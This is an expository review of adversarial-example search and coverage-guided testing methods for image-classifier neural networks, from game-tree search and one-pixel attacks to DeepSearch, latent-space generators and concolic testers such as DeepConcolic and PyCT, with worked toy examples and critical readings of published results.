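1. It starts from the original image and follows moves it has already tried, favouring those with a high average reward but also those it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of the explored part, it adds the possible next moves.
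3. From each new move it plays random turns until the game ends, choosing keypoints by strength and pixels by probability.
4. It adds the reward to the record of every move that led there.

After a set time, the tool commits to the move with the highest average reward and continues from there. A user can stop it at any point and take the best adversarial example found so far.

If the search runs long enough to explore the whole game, it finds the nearest adversarial example among the "τ-grid images", in which every coordinate differs from the original by a whole multiple of τ. This guarantee is asymptotic and doesn't cover images between grid points. For example, with τ = 0.04 and an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the only grid image in the toy problem is the seed itself, so the search would miss the failure at (0.57, 0.33).

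To cover the gaps, Wicker and colleagues assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its confidence in a class changes by less than some constant ħ times the distance moved. They define ℓ as the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs with different labels, and require

τ ≤ 2ℓ / ħ

Moving τ/2 away from a grid image then changes the confidence by less than ℓ, too little to change the label. If no grid image within distance d fails, they conclude that no image within d fails.

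For a continuous network, no positive τ is small enough to meet the condition, because two inputs just on either side of a decision boundary can have almost equal confidence, which makes the smallest difference zero. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but such an estimate can miss closer pairs. The theorem also measures distance as the sum of all coordinate changes (L1). Under that measure, neighbourhoods of radius τ/2 around the grid images leave gaps between them if an image has two or more coordinates. In practice the tool searches for failures, and finding none doesn't prove that the network is safe.

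The game did well as a search method. With one minute per image on 1,000 MNIST images, it changed 14.1 coordinates on average. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack changed 8.5, and two versions of JSMA, a white-box attack that uses gradients to rank pixels, changed 17 and 20. On CIFAR-10, the game changed 9 coordinates, Carlini–Wagner 5.8 and JSMA 20 to 25. The figures for the other attacks come from Carlini and Wagner's paper, not from new runs. The 5.8 counts whole pixels, each of which has three colour coordinates, so the comparable number could be as high as 17.4.

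The researchers also tested the winning network from a public contest to classify traffic lights in dashboard photographs. Changing an average of 4.85 of an image's 37,632 coordinates was enough to cause a misclassification, and the search took 0.3 seconds per image. They also made the network label as green all 500 images that it had not already labeled green, with 3.23 changes on average. These L0 distances are very small, but each change can take a pixel value from one extreme to the other, far outside any usual L-infinity budget.

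### Differential evolution

Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by combining them. For each candidate it builds a challenger from three others chosen at random,

v = x₁ + F · (x₂ − x₃)

where F is a fixed scaling factor. It usually mixes some coordinates of the old candidate into the challenger, then tests the challenger and keeps the better of the two. While the candidates are spread out, the differences between them are large and so are the steps. As they converge, the steps shrink.

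Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used this method to find a change to a single pixel that changes the label. Each candidate consists of the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the search starts with 400 candidates. A candidate is better if it lowers the network's confidence in the correct label, so this search does need confidence scores.

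Changing one pixel was enough to alter the classification of 68.36% of test images in Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10 and 16.04% of ImageNet test images. The success rate depends heavily on the setup. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports rates of 64% to 72% for three networks on the Kaggle data, but only 23% to 35% on the original CIFAR-10, where the attack was more restricted. The rate also depends on how success is defined. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), which reuses the search with the same settings, counts a success only if the network labelled the original image correctly.

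As in the game, a changed pixel can take any colour and may be easy to see. In the 2018 work on attacking convolutional networks, the researchers spread the change over five pixels and added a term to keep it small. The average change to each colour value was 19.39 on the 0–255 scale, and they judged that the result looked as good as a one-pixel change or better.

BMI-FGSM, a black-box version of the iterated FGSM attack by Lin and colleagues, evolves 100 candidate guesses at the sign of the gradient. Each guess is a list with +1 or −1 for every coordinate of the image. To test a guess, the tool moves the image in that direction and measures the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring other label. The toy network has only four possible guesses. With a step of 0.03, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) leave the margin at 0.05, (+1, −1) raises it to 0.11, and (−1, +1) lowers it to −0.01.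 The last guess is the best, and it matches the true sign of the gradient, which FGSM uses.

After a number of generations, the tool takes a small permanent step in the best direction and restarts the evolution from the new image. Two additions make this work on large images. The trial steps are longer than the permanent ones, so the search can get past a nearby local minimum, and the best 20% of guesses carry over to the next round. Success on ImageNet fell from 98.6% to 70.3% without the longer trial steps, and to zero without the carried-over guesses.

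Lin and colleagues compared BMI-FGSM with three other attacks. MI-FGSM is the white-box attack that it imitates, and ZOO is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from pairs of nearby queries. When any wrong label counted, every attack succeeded on at least 98.6% of images, but the average time per image differed enormously:

| Attack | Access | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
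| MI-FGSM | white-box | 0.1 s | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 min |
| Carlini–Wagner | white-box | 33.4 s | 11.3 s | 8.2 min |
| BMI-FGSM | black-box | 16.7 s | 20.6 s | 7.4 min |
| ZOO | black-box | 68.4 s | 143.9 s | 18.1 min |

BMI-FGSM, the black-box search, matched the success rates of the gradient attack MI-FGSM but made larger changes to the images. On CIFAR-10, the researchers allowed BMI-FGSM an L-infinity change of 0.2 and MI-FGSM only 0.05, and the average changes were 0.034 and 0.020. On ImageNet, the average change was 0.025 for BMI-FGSM, about eight times the 0.003 for MI-FGSM.

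Lin and colleagues report times for these runs but no query counts. Their settings allow up to 2,000 generations of 100 candidates, or about 200,000 queries per image. On ImageNet the first success came at generation 861 on average, which implies about 86,000 queries.

The test on Alibaba's commercial image-recognition service used a much smaller query budget. The service costs about $1.50 per 5,000 queries and returns at most five labels with scores. With up to 5,000 queries per image and an L-infinity limit of 0.1, BMI-FGSM changed the top label on 23 of 25 images (92%). This was an easier goal than in the ImageNet runs, where the correct label had to drop out of the top five. The sample is small, but the result shows that a customer can find failures in a hidden network for a dollar or two per image.

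### DeepSearch

*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) reduced the number of queries to a few hundred with a search that uses no population and picks its directions deterministically. An L-infinity budget limits each coordinate to an interval, so the allowed images form a box. If the network were linear, the smallest margin would be at a corner of the box, and one query per coordinate would be enough to find that corner.

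DeepSearch starts at the corner where every coordinate has its lowest value. It tests separately whether raising each coordinate to its highest value would reduce the margin, then applies all the margin-reducing changes together. With a budget of 0.03 on the toy network, it starts at (0.57, 0.27), where the margin is 0.05. Raising x1 to 0.63 increases the margin to 0.11, so x1 stays at 0.57. Raising x2 to 0.33 lowers the margin to −0.01, and the label changes. Real networks aren't linear, so if the new corner doesn't change the label, the search can repeat from there. With more than two labels, it can target whichever rival label currently has the smallest margin.

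Querying once per coordinate would still take thousands of queries per image. DeepSearch therefore changes square blocks of neighbouring pixels together, and splits each block into four only if the coarse search fails. With 4 × 4 blocks, a CIFAR-10 image has 192 groups instead of 3,072 coordinates. The median attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network took 196 queries, so one pass over the blocks was usually enough. Grouping reduced the average on that network from 462 queries to 247.

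Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSearch with four other black-box attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images per network. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The budget was an L-infinity change of 8 on the 0–255 scale, with at most 20,000 queries per image (10,000 on ImageNet). The table gives success rates and the average number of queries:

| Attack | SVHN (wide ResNet) | CIFAR-10 (wide ResNet) | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
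|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearch | 100%, 229 | 100%, 247 | 99.3%, 561 |
| Parsimonious | 100%, 337 | 100%, 339 | 98.3%, 660 |
| Bandits | 99.2%, 762 | 92.6%, 838 | 92.1%, 930 |
| SimBA | 84.7%, 1,675 | 71.6%, 1,311 | 61%, 4,379 |
| QL-NES | 62.4%, 2,157 | 52.8%, 1,360 | 90.3%, 2,300 |

QL-NES and Bandits estimate the gradient from queries, and SimBA adds or subtracts one random direction at a time. Parsimonious, the closest competitor, also searches the corners of the box. The averages include only successful attacks, which makes methods that fail on the difficult images look better, so DeepSearch's lead over the last three is if anything larger than it looks. Adversarial training made the networks much harder to attack, and DeepSearch's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 47.7%.

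Once DeepSearch finds a failing image, its refinement stage shrinks the box around the original until that image no longer fails, then searches the smaller box for another failure. In the toy problem, this moves the failure from a distance of 0.03 towards 0.025, where the label changes. After refinement, the average L-infinity change on CIFAR-10 was 1.64% of the image's largest pixel value, against 3.36% for Parsimonious. However, Zhang and colleagues do not count the queries that refinement uses. Before refinement, each failure is at a corner of the box, where the change is as large as the box allows, so a tester needs more than 247 queries to get the smaller changes.

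### Searching a space of realistic images

Given 1,000 seed images, these searches return up to 1,000 slightly altered copies. In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) argue that networks often fail on inputs that are rare in the training data, such as unusual combinations of ordinary features, and that changing pixels doesn't produce such inputs.

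The tool CIT4DNN uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the same kind of data as the network under test. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. These lists form the latent space, whose dimensions can correspond to features like a digit's slant or stroke thickness. *SINVAD* (2020) had already searched a latent space for test images. CIT4DNN instead covers the space systematically, using a method that software engineers use to test programs with many settings.

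The tool divides each latent dimension into intervals of equal probability and builds a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of intervals for any t dimensions appears at least once. For MNIST, Dola and colleagues give an example with nine dimensions, 20 intervals and t = 3. Testing every combination across all nine dimensions would take 20^9 images, about 512 billion. Because each image covers many three-way combinations at once, covering all of those takes far fewer images, though at least 20^3, or 8,000.

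To produce rare images, CIT4DNN restricts the array to a thin shell far from the centre of the latent space. In the MNIST example, the shell lies outside the region that holds 99.99% of the probability. The array depends only on the number of latent dimensions, so testers can reuse it for other networks and data. CIT4DNN chooses its tests without querying the network, then uses one query per image to run them.

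The tool reached 9 times SINVAD's coverage of the latent space, found 6.5 times as many faults and ran 90 times faster. For rare inputs, it found 111 times as many faults. The fault counts are more informative than the coverage figure, since a covering array reaches full coverage by construction. However, these faults are not adversarial examples. A generated image has no seed from which to inherit a label, so the tool uses disagreement between networks as its oracle, as DeepXplore does.

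DiffGAN, a tool by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, aims to generate inputs on which two models disagree, to help a developer choose between models of similar accuracy. Ordinary adversarial examples are poor at exposing such disagreements. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which only 18 of 10,000 MNIST adversarial examples made two models disagree.

DiffGAN searches the latent space of a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. It starts with 100 random latent vectors, turns each into an image and runs the two models under test on it. A vector's divergence score is higher when the models' probabilities are further apart, and gains 1 if their labels differ. Its diversity score is higher when its image is less like those already found to make the models disagree. A genetic algorithm, NSGA-II,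 then breeds new vectors from those with the best combinations of the two scores.

An experiment on a pair of CIFAR-10 models shows what each score contributes:

| Search guided by | Disagreements found | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | 109,146 | 739 |
| Both | 80,700 | 2,397 |
| Diversity only | 14,538 | 2,656 |

With its coverage term, DeepXplore also found fewer but more varied failures, though the gain in variety was small. The search here finds about a quarter fewer disagreements but more than triples the diversity score, which measures how spread out the images are in the features of a separate network.

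Over eight pairs of models, DiffGAN found on average about four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, a black-box fuzzer that mutates seed images, in the same search time. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one MNIST pair to almost 9 for a CIFAR-10 pair. The search time excludes training the GAN, although one GAN can be used for every pair of models for the same data. Human judges accepted between 71% and 91% of DiffGAN's images as usable, depending on the pair.

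More recent work returns to seeds but stays in the latent space. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation for Testing* (Duan, 2025) presents ARGUS, a generator that found a failure for every original image and reached up to four times the error rate of the best competing method. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) simplifies the search further with a tool called LATTE. LATTE encodes a seed and an "anchor", a real image from another class, and moves the seed's code part of the way towards the anchor's. It replaces the result with the nearest entries in a fixed codebook learned from real images, then decodes it. Each pair of seed and anchor yields one image and needs one query to the network, and the label alone is enough to judge it. Different anchors move the seed's code in different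 directions, so variety doesn't depend on feedback from the network.

On ten models and five data sets, LATTE exposed more failures, and more varied ones, than SINVAD, CIT4DNN and a third latent-space tool with the same testing budgets. But moving a digit 8 towards a 9 can eventually produce a real 9, for which a new label is correct. LATTE relies on short steps to avoid this. Duan and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they define a failure. They call a change in a single model's answer a sign of unstable decisions and do not claim that the new answer is wrong.

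## Concolic generators and their authors' experiments

LATTE and the other latent-space tools search for realistic images without using information about how the network computes its answer. A concolic generator writes that computation as formulas and solves them for an input that will make the network behave in a new way.

Concolic testing was developed for ordinary programs. *ConcoLixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) credits two tools, DART and CUTE, with introducing it, and reports that it has since found defects in operating systems and network protocols. Suppose a program crashes only when 3x + 5 equals 9,128. The tester runs the program on an ordinary input, say x = 1, and records each condition the run meets and its outcome, here 3x + 5 ≠ 9,128. The tester then reverses one recorded condition, keeps the earlier ones unchanged, and gives the result to a constraint solver, which returns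 x = 3,041. The tester runs the program on that value, records any new conditions and repeats the process.

A fuzzer can produce many inputs, but Huang and colleagues point out that it cannot guarantee any of them will meet a particular test objective, such as triggering a specific crash. Analysing the whole program symbolically would find the crash, but solvers slow down as formulas grow. A concolic tester only needs formulas for paths that branch off from one it has already run.

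Chen and colleagues describe three common problems in concolic testing. A call to an outside library may return a plain number, so the tester loses the formula that linked it to the input. The solver may fail on operations such as hashing. The tester may also keep solving for paths that run no new code. The first two problems also affect the testing of neural networks. Their tool uses a language model to suggest an input when the solver fails or progress stalls, which raised average line coverage by 8.6 to 17.0 percentage points on three groups of Python programs.

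### Why the method suits ReLU networks

In program code, a ReLU is a branch that depends on the sign of its sum, so an activation pattern corresponds to one path through a program. Along that path the network is linear, and so are the conditions for staying on it. In the toy network, the seed (0.6, 0.3) follows the path

x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 < 0

To find an input with a different pattern, the tester reverses one of these inequalities and solves the resulting linear program, for which fast solvers exist.

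Testing every path is difficult because n neurons allow up to 2^n activation patterns, or about 5 × 10^80 for the 268-neuron digit classifier that Pei and colleagues examined. Sun and colleagues consider it intractable to cover every pattern, so they have the user choose a smaller set of requirements. They show that even then, deciding whether any set of tests can satisfy a requirement is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

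### DeepConcolic's loop

DeepConcolic, the tool that Sun and colleagues built, takes a network, at least one starting input and a list of requirements. For neuron coverage, there is one requirement per hidden neuron, that some test should switch it on. The tool then works as follows:

1. It runs the network on the tests it has so far and crosses off the requirements they satisfy.
2. It picks the remaining requirement that is closest to being met, and the test that comes closest to meeting it. For neuron coverage, this means the inactive neuron whose sum is nearest to zero, after rescaling the layers to make their sums comparable.
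3. It writes down a target pattern in which the chosen neuron switches on and every neuron in earlier layers stays as it was for that test. The remaining neurons are free.
4. It solves a linear program for the input closest to the test that has the target pattern.
5. It keeps the new input if it lies within the allowed distance of some labelled image. Otherwise it tries again, and gives up on the requirement once it has spent a set amount of computation.

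The oracle checks the tests for wrong labels only after this loop ends. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage, because ordinary software testing also separates choosing tests from judging their results. The separation also means that nothing steers the search toward inputs near a decision boundary.

In the toy network, the seed leaves h2 off, with a sum of −0.1. The linear program for switching it on is

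minimise d

subject to |x1 − 0.6| ≤ d, |x2 − 0.3| ≤ d and x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0

The two inputs add up to 0.9 and need to reach 1. The smallest L-infinity change splits the missing 0.1 equally between them, which gives (0.65, 0.35) with d = 0.05. DeepConcolic counts a neuron as on when its sum is zero or more, so this input covers h2. But h2 still outputs zero and the scores are still 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B, so the label remains A.

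A tester who wants h2 to be clearly on could require x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0.04. The solution is then (0.67, 0.37), where score B is 0.33 and score A is 0.30, so the label changes to B. This failure is 0.07 from the seed. Raising both inputs together changes the label only when each moves by more than 0.0625. Lowering x1 and raising x2 changes it when each moves by just over 0.025, and h2 stays off. As in the DLFuzz example with the same neuron, covering a neuron is a different aim from crossing a decision boundary.

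A linear program could be set up to change the label directly. Keeping the seed's pattern and requiring score B to be at least score A gives x1 − x2 ≤ 0.25, and the nearest solution is (0.575, 0.325), on the boundary. DeepConcolic's requirements instead concern neurons. In their survey, Guo and colleagues criticise concolic testing of networks for staying at the neuron level, which they call a relatively shallow representation of what a network does.

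In deeper networks, several patterns in the earlier layers might allow the chosen neuron to switch on, but the linear program in step 3 can use only one, and DeepConcolic uses the current test's pattern. If the program has no solution, the neuron may still be able to switch on under another pattern.

Linear programming also limits the choice of distance. A linear program can express L-infinity, as the toy example shows, but not L2 or L0. For L0, DeepConcolic instead uses a global optimisation method that searches for the fewest pixels to change.

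### Sign-sign coverage

Neuron coverage treats each neuron separately. A stricter family of criteria comes from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a standard that NASA developed and that aviation guidance applies to the most critical software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* illustrates it with the decision

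((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

If b is not 0 and c is not 4, the decision is true exactly when a > 3, so two tests that differ only in this condition show its effect. Four well-chosen tests cover all three conditions, whereas trying every combination would take eight.

In the neural version, a neuron plays the part of the decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are the conditions. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons (p, s) in adjacent layers under sign-sign coverage if

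- p switches on or off between the two inputs,
- every other neuron in p's layer stays as it was, and
- s switches on or off.

The same paper's network with hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons has 260 hidden neurons but 12,793 such pairs. Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches must be on for one of the two inputs. It also takes far fewer tests than covering every on/off pattern of the hidden neurons, of which there can be up to 2^260.

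Two inputs can meet the definition even when the first neuron's switch did not cause the second's, as the paper's own example shows. Three neurons p, q and r feed into s, whose sum is 2p − 7q + r. For the first input, p is 0.4, q is 0 and r is off, so s is 0.8. For the second, p and r are off and q is 2, so s is −14. A sum of zero counts as on, so q is on both times, p is the only neuron in its layer to have switched, and the two inputs cover the pair (p, s). But it was the rise in q that turned s off. Switching p off alone would have reduced s to 0, which still counts as on. MC/DC can isolate a condition because conditions have only two values, but a neuron can change a great deal while staying on.

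Three related criteria replace one or both switches with a large change in value. In sign-value coverage, for example, p switches while s keeps its on or off state but changes in value by at least a chosen factor, which was 2 in the experiments.

The researchers trained ten small, fully connected networks on MNIST and generated tests with linear programming. Sign-sign coverage was 86.7% to 100%, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. For sign-value coverage, the share was 2.4% to 6.7%. Each linear program had 3,290 to 3,894 constraints and took less than a second on a laptop, so one call for each of the 12,793 pairs would take roughly three hours. To reduce the work, the researchers tested only the ten incoming connections with the largest weights for each neuron, and got similar coverage and shares of adversarial examples.

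### Adversarial examples as a by-product

Sun and colleagues tested DeepConcolic on one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network, with a 12-hour limit and at least ten runs per coverage result. They started from a single image for neuron coverage and from 1,000 images for sign-sign and boundary coverage, where they tried to cover only some of the neurons. Under the L-infinity norm, neuron coverage reached 97.6% on MNIST and 85.0% on CIFAR-10. DeepXplore reached lower coverage on both networks but finished in seconds.

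The table shows what percentage of the tests were adversarial examples:

| Criterion | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

No coverage criterion was best across all datasets and distances. Under L-infinity, neuron coverage produced a share of adversarial examples about 70 times that of boundary coverage on MNIST, but only a tenth of boundary coverage's share on CIFAR-10. Switching from L-infinity to L0 cut the share for neuron coverage by a factor of 26 on MNIST and raised it sevenfold on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues concluded that researchers should examine coverage criteria under several distances.

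The share varies just as much between studies. Sign-sign coverage with linear programming gave at least 5.8% on each of the ten MNIST networks and 0.02% on this one. The first figure is based on pairs of tests and the second on individual tests, but that cannot explain such a large gap. The networks and starting images also differed, so the share seems to depend on the set-up at least as much as on the criterion.

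These shares would be easier to interpret if Sun and colleagues had also measured how often random changes of the same size altered the label. If random changes did so as often, the constraint solving contributed coverage but no extra failures. Some of the tool's changes were large. Under L-infinity, it produced MNIST images in which black and white gradually swap places.

DeepConcolic's smallest changes are more impressive. With neuron coverage, it found adversarial examples on both networks in which no pixel had changed by more than 1/255, the limit below which Goodfellow and colleagues saw no good reason for a classifier to respond. Under L0, both criteria led to failures from a single changed pixel. With other criteria, the nearest failure could be much further away, such as 0.12 for sign-sign coverage on MNIST. These are the best cases from many runs, and the average distances that Sun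 and colleagues also plot are larger.

### Testing a Lipschitz constant

DeepConcolic can also test a proposed Lipschitz constant, the limit that Wicker and colleagues assumed on how fast a network's output changes with its input. Finding the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, but any pair of inputs with a higher ratio of output change to distance refutes a proposed one. (The printed definition compares activations in the input layer, for which the ratio would always be 1, so the experiments must have used a later layer.)

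The toy network shows why random pairs are bad at finding large ratios. Near the seed, moving x1 down and x2 up by 0.01 each changes score A by 0.02, a ratio of 2 under L-infinity. Moving both up by 0.01 changes neither score, so the ratio is 0. Random moves often come close to the best direction when there are only two inputs, but almost never when there are 784 pixels.

DeepConcolic starts from an image and searches a small box around it for a point that changes the output as much as possible. It then holds that point fixed and searches for a second point whose output differs most from the first, and keeps alternating which point it holds fixed. For one MNIST image, DeepConcolic reached a ratio of output difference to input difference of 10.38, while the highest among a million random pairs was 3.23 and most were below 2. Sun and colleagues also report clearly higher ratios than random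 testing over 50 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images.

A constant below 10.38 is therefore wrong for that network, although random testing would have suggested that 4 was safe. The result is little evidence about constraint solving, because the search used here is compass search, which tries steps along the coordinates and keeps those that help, without a linear program or a gradient. Sun and colleagues class it as symbolic analysis because it handles a set of test cases in a single run. A gradient attack that maximised the same ratio would have been a stronger baseline than random pairs.

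### The cost on larger networks

The networks in these experiments were small, and the linear program grows with every layer before the chosen neuron. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, ran a later version of DeepConcolic on a convolutional network with about 155,000 parameters. It classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes. They published the logs of three short runs:

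| Criterion and search | Iterations | Time | Coverage at start and end | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, L0 optimisation | 100 | under 1 minute | 36.5%, 56.9% | 4 |
| Neuron coverage, linear programming | 10 | under 15 minutes | 37.5%, 37.8% | 0 |
| Sign-sign coverage, linear programming | 10 | under 15 minutes | 0%, 0.003% | 0 |

The run with linear programming and neuron coverage used only the first activation layer, because deeper layers would have taken too long with the free solver. Sign-sign coverage needed a faster solver, and its linear programs typically had more than 100,000 constraints. The sign-sign run covered four pairs out of a total that the percentages in its log imply was about 116,000. At four pairs every 15 minutes, covering all of them would take about 300 days.

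These runs were demonstrations on single examples, but they explain why Berthier and colleagues added other search methods to the tool, including one that follows gradients and one that mutates inputs at random. They also added a filter that rejects new inputs too far from the training data, and a minimum size for each change. The minimum is partly random, so the solver doesn't always return the nearest possible input.

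### PyCT and branches in Python code

DeepConcolic translates a network into linear constraints, whereas PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, runs the network as ordinary code. In *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*, Yu, Chi and Chen (2024) rewrote the layers of several kinds of network as plain Python loops so that PyCT could trace each calculation.

PyCT replaces each input under test with a pair, a concrete number and a symbolic expression. Every operation updates both. Suppose that the tester fixes x1 at 0.6 in the toy network and makes x2 symbolic, with the starting pair (0.3, v). The two sums before the ReLUs become

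(0.3, 0.6 − v) and (−0.1, v − 0.4)

The concrete numbers decide which branch the program takes. The expressions record the conditions, here 0.6 − v ≥ 0 and v − 0.4 < 0. PyCT then creates one formula for each branch it did not take, reversing that condition and keeping those before it:

0.6 − v < 0

0.6 − v ≥ 0 and v − 0.4 ≥ 0

An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, tries to solve these formulas in turn. For the first, it might return v = 0.7. PyCT then runs the network on (0.6, 0.7), where score A is 0 and score B is 0.85, and stops because the label has changed. Otherwise, it would have added the new run's untaken branches to its list and continued.

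The solver returns any value that satisfies the formula, not necessarily the nearest one. Here it moved x2 by 0.4, although the label changes as soon as x2 passes 0.35, before any neuron switches. PyCT checks the label after every run and stops at the first failure, but its formulas, like DeepConcolic's, describe branches inside the network. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the solver moves one input of a small recurrent network from −0.8 to −10.28 to reach a new branch, and the label stays the same.

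Other activation functions take more work. The tanh function is a smooth curve with no branches, so Yu and colleagues added some artificially. Their code checks whether the input is 0, at least 3 or at most −3, and then applies the same formula in every case. The checks have no effect on the output, but they give PyCT conditions to reverse. The solver also cannot handle the exponential function. For inputs between 0 and 1, the code therefore records the bounds

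1 + x < exp(x) < 1 + 2x

and then continues with a plain number. From that point the tester has lost the formula, as with a library call in an ordinary program.

### Choosing pixels and choosing branches

A formula covering all 784 pixels of a digit would be far too large, so PyCT makes only a few pixels symbolic. Yu and colleagues chose these at random or by SHAP value, a measure from game theory. A pixel's SHAP value is its average contribution to the network's output over all combinations of the other pixels. In practice, the software estimates this average.

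They also compared two orders for solving the formulas. A queue takes the oldest first, which tends to mean branches early in the network, while a stack takes the newest and so the deepest. They attacked the first 100 MNIST test images with one symbolic pixel, then retried the failures with 4, 8, 16 and finally 32. Each attempt had 30 minutes on the convolutional networks and an hour on the other two, which read an image row by row. The table gives the share of images whose label changed by the end:

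| Network | SHAP pixels, queue | SHAP pixels, stack | Random pixels, queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 678 parameters | 53% | 87% | 6% |
| Convolutional, 2,418 parameters | 73% | 59% | 3% |
| Simple recurrent, 2,282 parameters | 62% | 9% | 12% |
| LSTM (recurrent with memory), 3,050 parameters | 60% | 4% | 2% |

The choice of pixels made a large difference on all four networks. Whether the stack or the queue worked better depended on the network. Yu and colleagues recommend the stack for convolutional networks when success matters more than speed. On the larger convolutional network, the queue was still ahead at the time limit, but they expected the stack to overtake it with more time. With a single pixel, the queue succeeded on only 1% to 4% of images.

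Most solver calls on these networks took less than a second. The symbolic run became the bottleneck on a larger LSTM, which had 53,301 parameters and classified film reviews. A run with one symbolic input took 890 seconds on average. With ten inputs it took almost six hours, and with 100 it did not finish within 12 hours. PyCT changed none of the labels.

Yu and colleagues also compared PyCT with DeepConcolic on 1,000 images and the two convolutional networks. PyCT changed the label of 71.1% of images on the smaller network and 18.0% on the larger, while DeepConcolic changed 7.2% and 1.1%. DeepConcolic's successes were much faster, averaging 5 seconds on the smaller network, compared with 317 seconds for PyCT with 32 pixels.

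PyCT looks for a changed label and stops when it finds one, whereas DeepConcolic aimed to raise neuron coverage. PyCT changed at most 32 pixels, while DeepConcolic could make a limited change to all of them. PyCT also had ten minutes for each number of pixels, or up to 50 minutes per image, and DeepConcolic had ten in total. On the smaller network, PyCT succeeded on 3.5% of images with four pixels, fewer than DeepConcolic, and overtook DeepConcolic only with eight pixels. Yu and colleagues suggest using both, with DeepConcolic for a quick first pass and PyCT for the remaining images.

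### Transformers and influence-guided search

*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended PyCT to Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A Transformer divides its input into positions and uses attention to combine information between them. For each position, attention computes a score for every position, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and takes a weighted average.

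Attention breaks the property that made ReLU networks convenient. Each score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, so fixing the path no longer makes the network linear. In a small example that Hong and colleagues work through, one input v is symbolic and starts at 2. Leaving out a shared factor, the scores for the first position are

3v² + 6v + 3 and 6v + 6

and those for the second are 6v + 6 and 12. A linear program can't handle the squared term, but an SMT solver can.

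The branches come from how programs compute softmax. To avoid very large numbers, programs subtract the highest score from the others before applying the exponential function, and they find the highest by comparing the scores one by one. At v = 2, the first score is higher for both positions. Reversing the comparison for the second position gives 12 > 6v + 6. The solver might return v = −3, which changes the network's label from 9 to 8.

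PyCT still calculates the exponentials from the current concrete numbers and treats the results as constants, so its formulas don't capture how the attention weights would change with the input. The solver may propose inputs that satisfy the formulas but don't behave as expected, or miss some that would have worked. Hong and colleagues run every candidate on the original network before counting it, so the approximation cannot produce a false success.

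A Transformer run creates many formulas, and solving them in order of arrival can waste time on branches that barely affect the answer. Hong and colleagues therefore give each branch b a priority:

priority(b) = (1 − α) · log10(influence(b) + ε) − α · log10(L + 1)

Influence is the average SHAP value, ignoring sign, of the neurons linked to the branch. L is the number of conditions on the path to the branch, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. The weight α runs from 0, which ranks branches by influence alone, to 1, which prefers the shortest paths. The ranking affects only the order in which the solver receives the formulas.

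The main experiment used a two-layer Transformer with about 397,000 parameters and the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images. PyCT could change one colour value of one pixel to any valid value, and had 30 minutes per image. It changed 56 labels when working in order of arrival and 60 with α = 0.6. With α = 0.6, the median time also fell from 467.7 to 230.1 seconds and the median path length from 746 to 285 conditions.

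Trying other values of α shows where the improvement came from:

| α | Labels changed, of 100 | Median time | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (influence only) | 40 | 1,800.1 s | 1,029 |
| 0.2 | 53 | 463.1 s | 804 |
| 0.4 | 58 | 232.1 s | 456 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 230.1 s | 285 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 267.7 s | 256 |
| 1 (path length only) | 60 | 238.5 s | 258 |

Ranking by influence alone was worse than not ranking at all. Ranking by path length alone, which needs no SHAP values, changed as many labels as the best mixture and took about eight seconds longer at the median. Hong and colleagues attribute the mixture's performance to balancing influence and path length, and the mixture also has the lowest average time. But solving short formulas first gives nearly all of the gain over solving them in order of arrival. The times also exclude the calculation of the SHAP values, which the researchers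 did not log and which could easily cancel the mixture's eight-second advantage.

Hong and colleagues also used SHAP values to choose which pixel to change. To test whether this choice alone explained the success, they assigned random values to the chosen pixel. This changed the label in only 1% to 5% of 100 tests, so solving for a value was far more effective than picking one at random.

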